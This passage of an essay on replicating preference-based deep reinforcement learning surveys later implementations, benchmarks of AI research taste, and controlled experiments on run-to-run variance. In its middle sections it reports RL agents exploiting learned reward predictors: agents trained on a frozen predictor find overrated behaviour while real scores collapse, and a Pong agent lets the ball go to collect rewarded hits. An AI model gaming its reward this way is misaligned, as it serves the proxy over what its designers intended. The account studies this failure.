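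Rahtz's division between engineering and research leaves out deciding which run to do next and what to conclude from it, a skill he had practised for months. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, count this skill as part of research taste and measure it separately from coding. In their test, a person or an AI model proposes experiments on one of eight machine-learning problems, and the same AI agent always writes the code and runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single GPU. The researchers recruited 24 experts for the comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

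The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. TasteVal's designers chose problems with little noise in the scoring, so this weakness might hurt a model more in deep RL.

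More thinking between runs seemed to help models as well. The researchers made one version of Opus 5.0 keep reasoning until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It often predicted results and listed reasons for stopping a run early, much as Rahtz had learned to do. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

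TasteVal gives every participant a fixed problem, so it doesn't test choosing ideas, which Rahtz found hardest. Researchers at Anthropic came closer with TASTE (2026), which tests the ability to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers on 77 percent of its 92 pairs. Fable 5, the best model they tried, agreed on 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

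## What other implementations and controlled experiments found

Rahtz describes one programmer's work on one program, so readers can't tell from his account alone which difficulties were specific to his work and which anyone using the method should expect. Other implementations help to separate the two. Researchers have also run controlled experiments, repeating a run many times or changing one setting at a time, to measure how much of the instability comes from deep RL in general.

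### A different RL algorithm on the same games

Ibarz and colleagues kept almost the same reward predictor as the 2017 paper but trained the policy with DQN (deep Q-network). DQN estimates how much future reward each possible action would bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from a large store of past steps, and the program recalculates a step's reward with the current predictor each time it trains on that step, so it doesn't use outdated rewards.

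Their main aim was to combine comparisons with demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert playing the game, but they also trained agents from comparisons alone. Six of their games had appeared in the 2017 paper, and they set the scores side by side:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 comparisons | 2017 system, 5,500 comparisons | 2017 system, 3,300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
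| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

The two systems are about equal in Pong. In Enduro the 2017 system scored nothing and the DQN version 1,600, while in BeamRider the 2017 system scored about three times as much as the DQN version. The zeros for Enduro must come from training on synthetic preferences, because the 2017 agent trained on human comparisons did well in that game. The number of comparisons can't explain the gap in Enduro, since the DQN version scored 1,400 with only 3,400 comparisons.

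Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences to the RL algorithm, though they had also dropped the ensemble. They ran each setting three times, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In BeamRider and Qbert, for example, the DQN agents did worse with more comparisons.

A single replication can't provide this kind of comparison. Rahtz's program worked in Pong, but both algorithms do well in Pong, so his result is only weak evidence of how the same program would do in BeamRider or Breakout.

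Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random, as Rahtz did. They report that choosing questions by the ensemble's disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed the predictor's updates. They give no figures, and three of them had worked on the 2017 paper, so their report is only partly independent support.

They also tried to reduce the sensitivity to reward scale that had caused Rahtz major problems. They tried a variant of DQN that learns the whole range of possible future rewards instead of only the average, which should in theory be less affected by badly scaled rewards, but they couldn't get it to train stably.

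### What experienced teams ran into

Ibarz and colleagues, a team that included the method's inventors, made a mistake similar to Rahtz's missing pixel normalisation. They blacked out the score on the screen, as the 2017 team had done, but did it slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames. This mismatch, which a person would hardly notice, reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The team tried adding noise and regularisation to make the agent more robust, but every attempt hurt performance.

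Rahtz had found that a predictor can look accurate while the policy fails to learn. Ibarz and colleagues found the reverse in Enduro, where the predictor's loss was high but the agents played better than the human expert. The loss was more than four times the lowest possible, which isn't zero because every tie adds at least 0.69. This was the worst ratio of the nine games. Enduro's score changes in such small steps that the synthetic preferences were often between nearly identical clips. The predictor got many of these wrong but learned the events that matter, such as crashes.

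They also froze the predictor from their best run in each game and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found behaviour that the predictor overrated, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When the predictor kept receiving fresh comparisons, they saw only temporary drops in score. This matches the endless Pong rallies reported in 2017 and supports running all the parts together, even though that design made Rahtz's program hard to debug.

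Agents trained on human answers did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic ones in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in BeamRider. In Pong the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball go and getting an easy hit after the restart. Rahtz had taken it as a good sign that his Pong predictor rewarded hits, but his preferences were synthetic and followed the real score. With human answers, rewarding hits can encourage the agent to lose points. This analysis by Ibarz and colleagues included only one run per game with human answers, so another annotator might have produced a different result.

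### Too little variety in the clips

Failures in large environments are hard to trace to one part of a system. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, a set of very small tasks that each test one ability, much as a unit test checks a single function. They used these tasks to test the 2017 method and several algorithms that learn from demonstrations, with 15 seeds each and synthetic preferences.

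They tested a version of the 2017 method from code that Adam Gleave, one of the team, had published for comparing reward models. They don't cite Rahtz, and there is no sign that the code descends from his. The only visible link is that they thank Cody Wild, who reworked Rahtz's code that spring, for comments on a draft.

One of Freire and colleagues' tasks resembles Rahtz's moving dot. The agent starts in the corner of a small grid and earns reward for staying in the centre. It sees its own coordinates mixed with random numbers. Freire and colleagues varied how many random numbers it saw and trained 24 agents at each level. With 5, the results differed widely between seeds. With 500, they differed less, but even the best agents did worse. The average was higher at 50 than at either extreme.

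Freire and colleagues suggest that useless noise helps because the method compares too narrow a range of clips, and noise makes the agent's behaviour more varied. The clips come from a policy that is trying to maximise the predicted reward. Suppose the agent reaches a very good situation that no clip has shown. The predictor's estimate for it is more or less random, and so probably lower than its estimate for a fairly good situation that clips have shown. Training then steers the agent away from the new situation, which stops appearing in the clips, so the predictor never gets the comparisons that would correct its estimate. Whether a run avoids this problem depends on luck, and so on the seed.

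They tried three remedies:

- They slowed the policy's learning, so that it stayed varied for longer.
- They made the agent take a random action 10 percent of the time while it was producing clips for comparison.
- They gave the agent a bonus for situations that were rare in earlier comparisons.

The random actions gave the most stable results, with scores on every task about the same as before or much higher. The bonus helped on a task where the agent must make ten correct choices in a row before it gets any reward, but the agent did poorly on two tasks with many possible states, perhaps because it explored too much. Slower learning brought only a modest gain on the ten-choice task.

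This flaw might explain why two of Rahtz's three reruns failed on the dot task, but Freire and colleagues didn't test his code. His program also differed from theirs in important ways, since it learned from images and used a different RL algorithm. Their small tasks can isolate a cause in a way that his eight months of debugging could not, but without images they could never have exposed his missing pixel normalisation.

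Another task shows a limitation of learning only from comparisons. The agent receives the same reward at every step and can either continue or end the episode. It should continue if the reward is +1 and stop if it is −1. But any two clips of equal length have the same total reward, so every comparison is a tie, and the predictor keeps its random initial values and never learns whether the reward is positive or negative. Some runs matched the best possible policy and others did no better than random, even though nothing was wrong with the code. The 2017 team had avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent.

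Freire and colleagues also ran three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations, on the same two tasks. Two of them tended to prolong episodes and the third tended to end them, so each succeeded on one task and failed on the other. A researcher who tried only one implementation could easily have mistaken a quirk of its code for a property of the algorithm.

### Code for other people to use

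The Berkeley version of Rahtz's code also lets a user start from a partly trained policy, which could spare the person giving feedback from judging clips of random behaviour. Its documentation repeats Rahtz's milestones and adds no scores for other games. The Berkeley version is evidence that researchers found his code worth building on, but it doesn't test the method further.

The imitation library is a separate, broader project. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) present it in *IMITATION* as a source of reliable versions of seven algorithms, including the 2017 method, for researchers to compare their own work against. Automated tests run 98 percent of its code. The paper's table of scores covers only four algorithms that learn from demonstrations, so it leaves out the 2017 method.

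A likely reason is that the preference method still needed tuning in every environment, as the developer taufeeque9 (2023) noted in *Add scripts and configs for hyperparameter tuning*. imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, a later set of results with ten runs per task, covers the same four algorithms. In December 2023, ernestum (2023) opened a draft for the missing tests, *PC Benchmarks*, and the next month listed the settings to search.

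In the library's own example of the method, the agent hardly learned its task, Pendulum, which is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. A perfect score is close to zero. According to *Complete PR #771 (Tune preference comparison example hyperparameters)*, a code change co-written by Timo Kaufmann, the example usually ended below −1,000, which counts as failure. High test coverage had not prevented this, because a test can run a line of code without checking that an agent learns. Rahtz's end-to-end tests were meant to check for learning.

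To fix the example, the developers searched over 14 settings and repeated runs up to 100 times to average out differences between random seeds. With the settings they chose, 79 of 100 runs scored above −200 and 2 fell below −800. They also took 5 percent of the clips from partly random behaviour, which is close to the remedy that worked best for Freire and colleagues. Because the developers changed many settings at once and trained for ten times as many steps, it is unclear from these runs how much the random behaviour helped.

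imitation's first stable release included the new example, but with settings that differ from those behind the 79 successes. The example has 5 rounds of comparisons instead of 60, for instance, with a note that 60 would perform better. The tutorial runs are shorter still. In the output printed in imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, the predictor's accuracy on its training comparisons rises from 15 to about 96 percent, while the agent's score stays near −1,200. Here the cause is harmless, because the developers kept the demonstration short and tell users to train for longer. But these are also the symptoms that Rahtz saw for months, and from the two numbers alone a beginner could not tell a short run from a bug.

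The software company AE Studio tried to make the method easier to follow. *DIY RLHF a simple implementation for hands on experience* describes its program, which runs the stages in turn, one batch of clips at a time, instead of all at once. This removes many of the timing problems that Rahtz had to solve, and lets a user take a break without the predictor overfitting to old answers. The predictor and agent take fewer than 600 lines of code.

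AE Studio's program learned to balance a pole on a cart in under half an hour, including the time spent judging clips. But in Pong, the agent stayed in the lower half of the screen and lost every ball that came through the upper half. AE Studio thought more training would fix this but didn't continue.

### How much identical runs differ

Alex Irpan, a researcher at Google Brain, had a similar experience with an RL algorithm that didn't involve human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he recounts that he expected to reproduce the published algorithm in two to three weeks but took six because of several bugs. He already knew deep RL, and the algorithm's first author was an intern at the same laboratory and could answer his questions. Rahtz's delay therefore can't be attributed simply to inexperience or to working alone.

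After fixing the bugs, Irpan ran the program on Pendulum with ten seeds and the true reward. Seven runs worked and three failed. He wrote that a 30 percent failure rate "counts as working" in deep RL, whereas in supervised learning it would have convinced him he had a bug. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined OpenAI when he spent about six weeks getting a simple RL program, written from scratch, to work half the time.

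Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. With three failures, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent. In the imitation example, 2 of 100 runs fell below −800, which gives an interval of about 0.2 to 7 percent, even though that agent had to learn from a predicted reward. The comparison is loose, because the programs used different algorithms and the imitation developers had tuned their settings on this task. But it suggests that developers can greatly reduce a high failure rate in deep RL, at least on a small task, if they use enough repeated runs to guide the tuning.

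The most systematic experiments came a few months before Rahtz's post. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested four RL algorithms on simulated robots, mostly with OpenAI's Baselines code, which Rahtz also used. They changed one factor at a time and ran each version five times with different seeds.

To study the effect of the seed, they ran TRPO, the algorithm from the 2017 robotics tasks, ten times on a running robot called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A researcher who had changed something else between the groups would likely have credited the difference to that change.

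Henderson and colleagues don't say how they chose the groups, which affects what their result means. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. If the results follow a bell curve and someone puts the five best runs in one group, the same kind of test will typically give a p-value of about 0.003, even when the runs differ only by chance. Irpan reads the experiment as a demonstration of what careful selection can produce. It shows that five runs can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show that they usually are.

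Henderson and colleagues also ran experiments whose results don't depend on how the runs are grouped. In one, they enlarged the policy network's two layers from 64 units each to 400 and 300. On the hopper task, the average score of PPO, a successor to TRPO, fell from 2,790 to 61, while TRPO's rose slightly. In another, they multiplied the rewards by a constant, and in one example the agent failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. The effect varied between tasks, so no single scale was safe for all of them. These results directly support Rahtz's diagnosis that a mistake in scaling the reward can by itself stop an agent from learning.

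They also compared different teams' implementations of TRPO, using the same network. The figures are average scores over five runs, with the standard error:

| Task | First implementation | Second implementation | Third implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,303 ± 89 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,939 ± 140 | 834 ± 317 | 205 ± 256 |

The third implementation was the best on one task and by far the worst on the other. Someone who follows Rahtz's advice and builds a larger system on an existing RL program avoids writing new bugs but still inherits that program's strengths and weaknesses.

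Comparing two versions of a program properly takes many more runs than the three Rahtz did. If a fix raised the success rate from one in three to two in three, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement would need about 34 runs of each version, by the standard sample-size formula. At Rahtz's lower price of $5 for a run of Pong, checking that one change would cost $340.

Controlled experiments leave out debugging. Henderson and colleagues started with programs that already worked and measured how the results varied. They could quantify effects that Rahtz could only suspect, but their design doesn't show how someone finds the fault in a broken program, or how random failures hide it. A detailed record of a single project is more useful for that.

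### Copying a language-model program

Replications of preference training for language models can set a stricter standard than Rahtz's milestones. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a project to rebuild the program that OpenAI had released in 2019 for training language models from human preferences. The project aimed to match the original's learning curves, which show how its results changed during training, and to list the small code details needed to match them. It used this program because OpenAI had tested it thoroughly.

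Matching a whole curve can reveal faults that still let the model reach an acceptable final score. But it requires a trustworthy original, and any mistake in the original will be copied. Rahtz built his program from a written description, which made errors more likely but also tested whether the description was good enough to work from.

The failure rates measured on Pendulum or simulated robots don't carry over to language models, which have already learned to write before preference training begins. The agents in these experiments started from random behaviour and could fail to learn anything.
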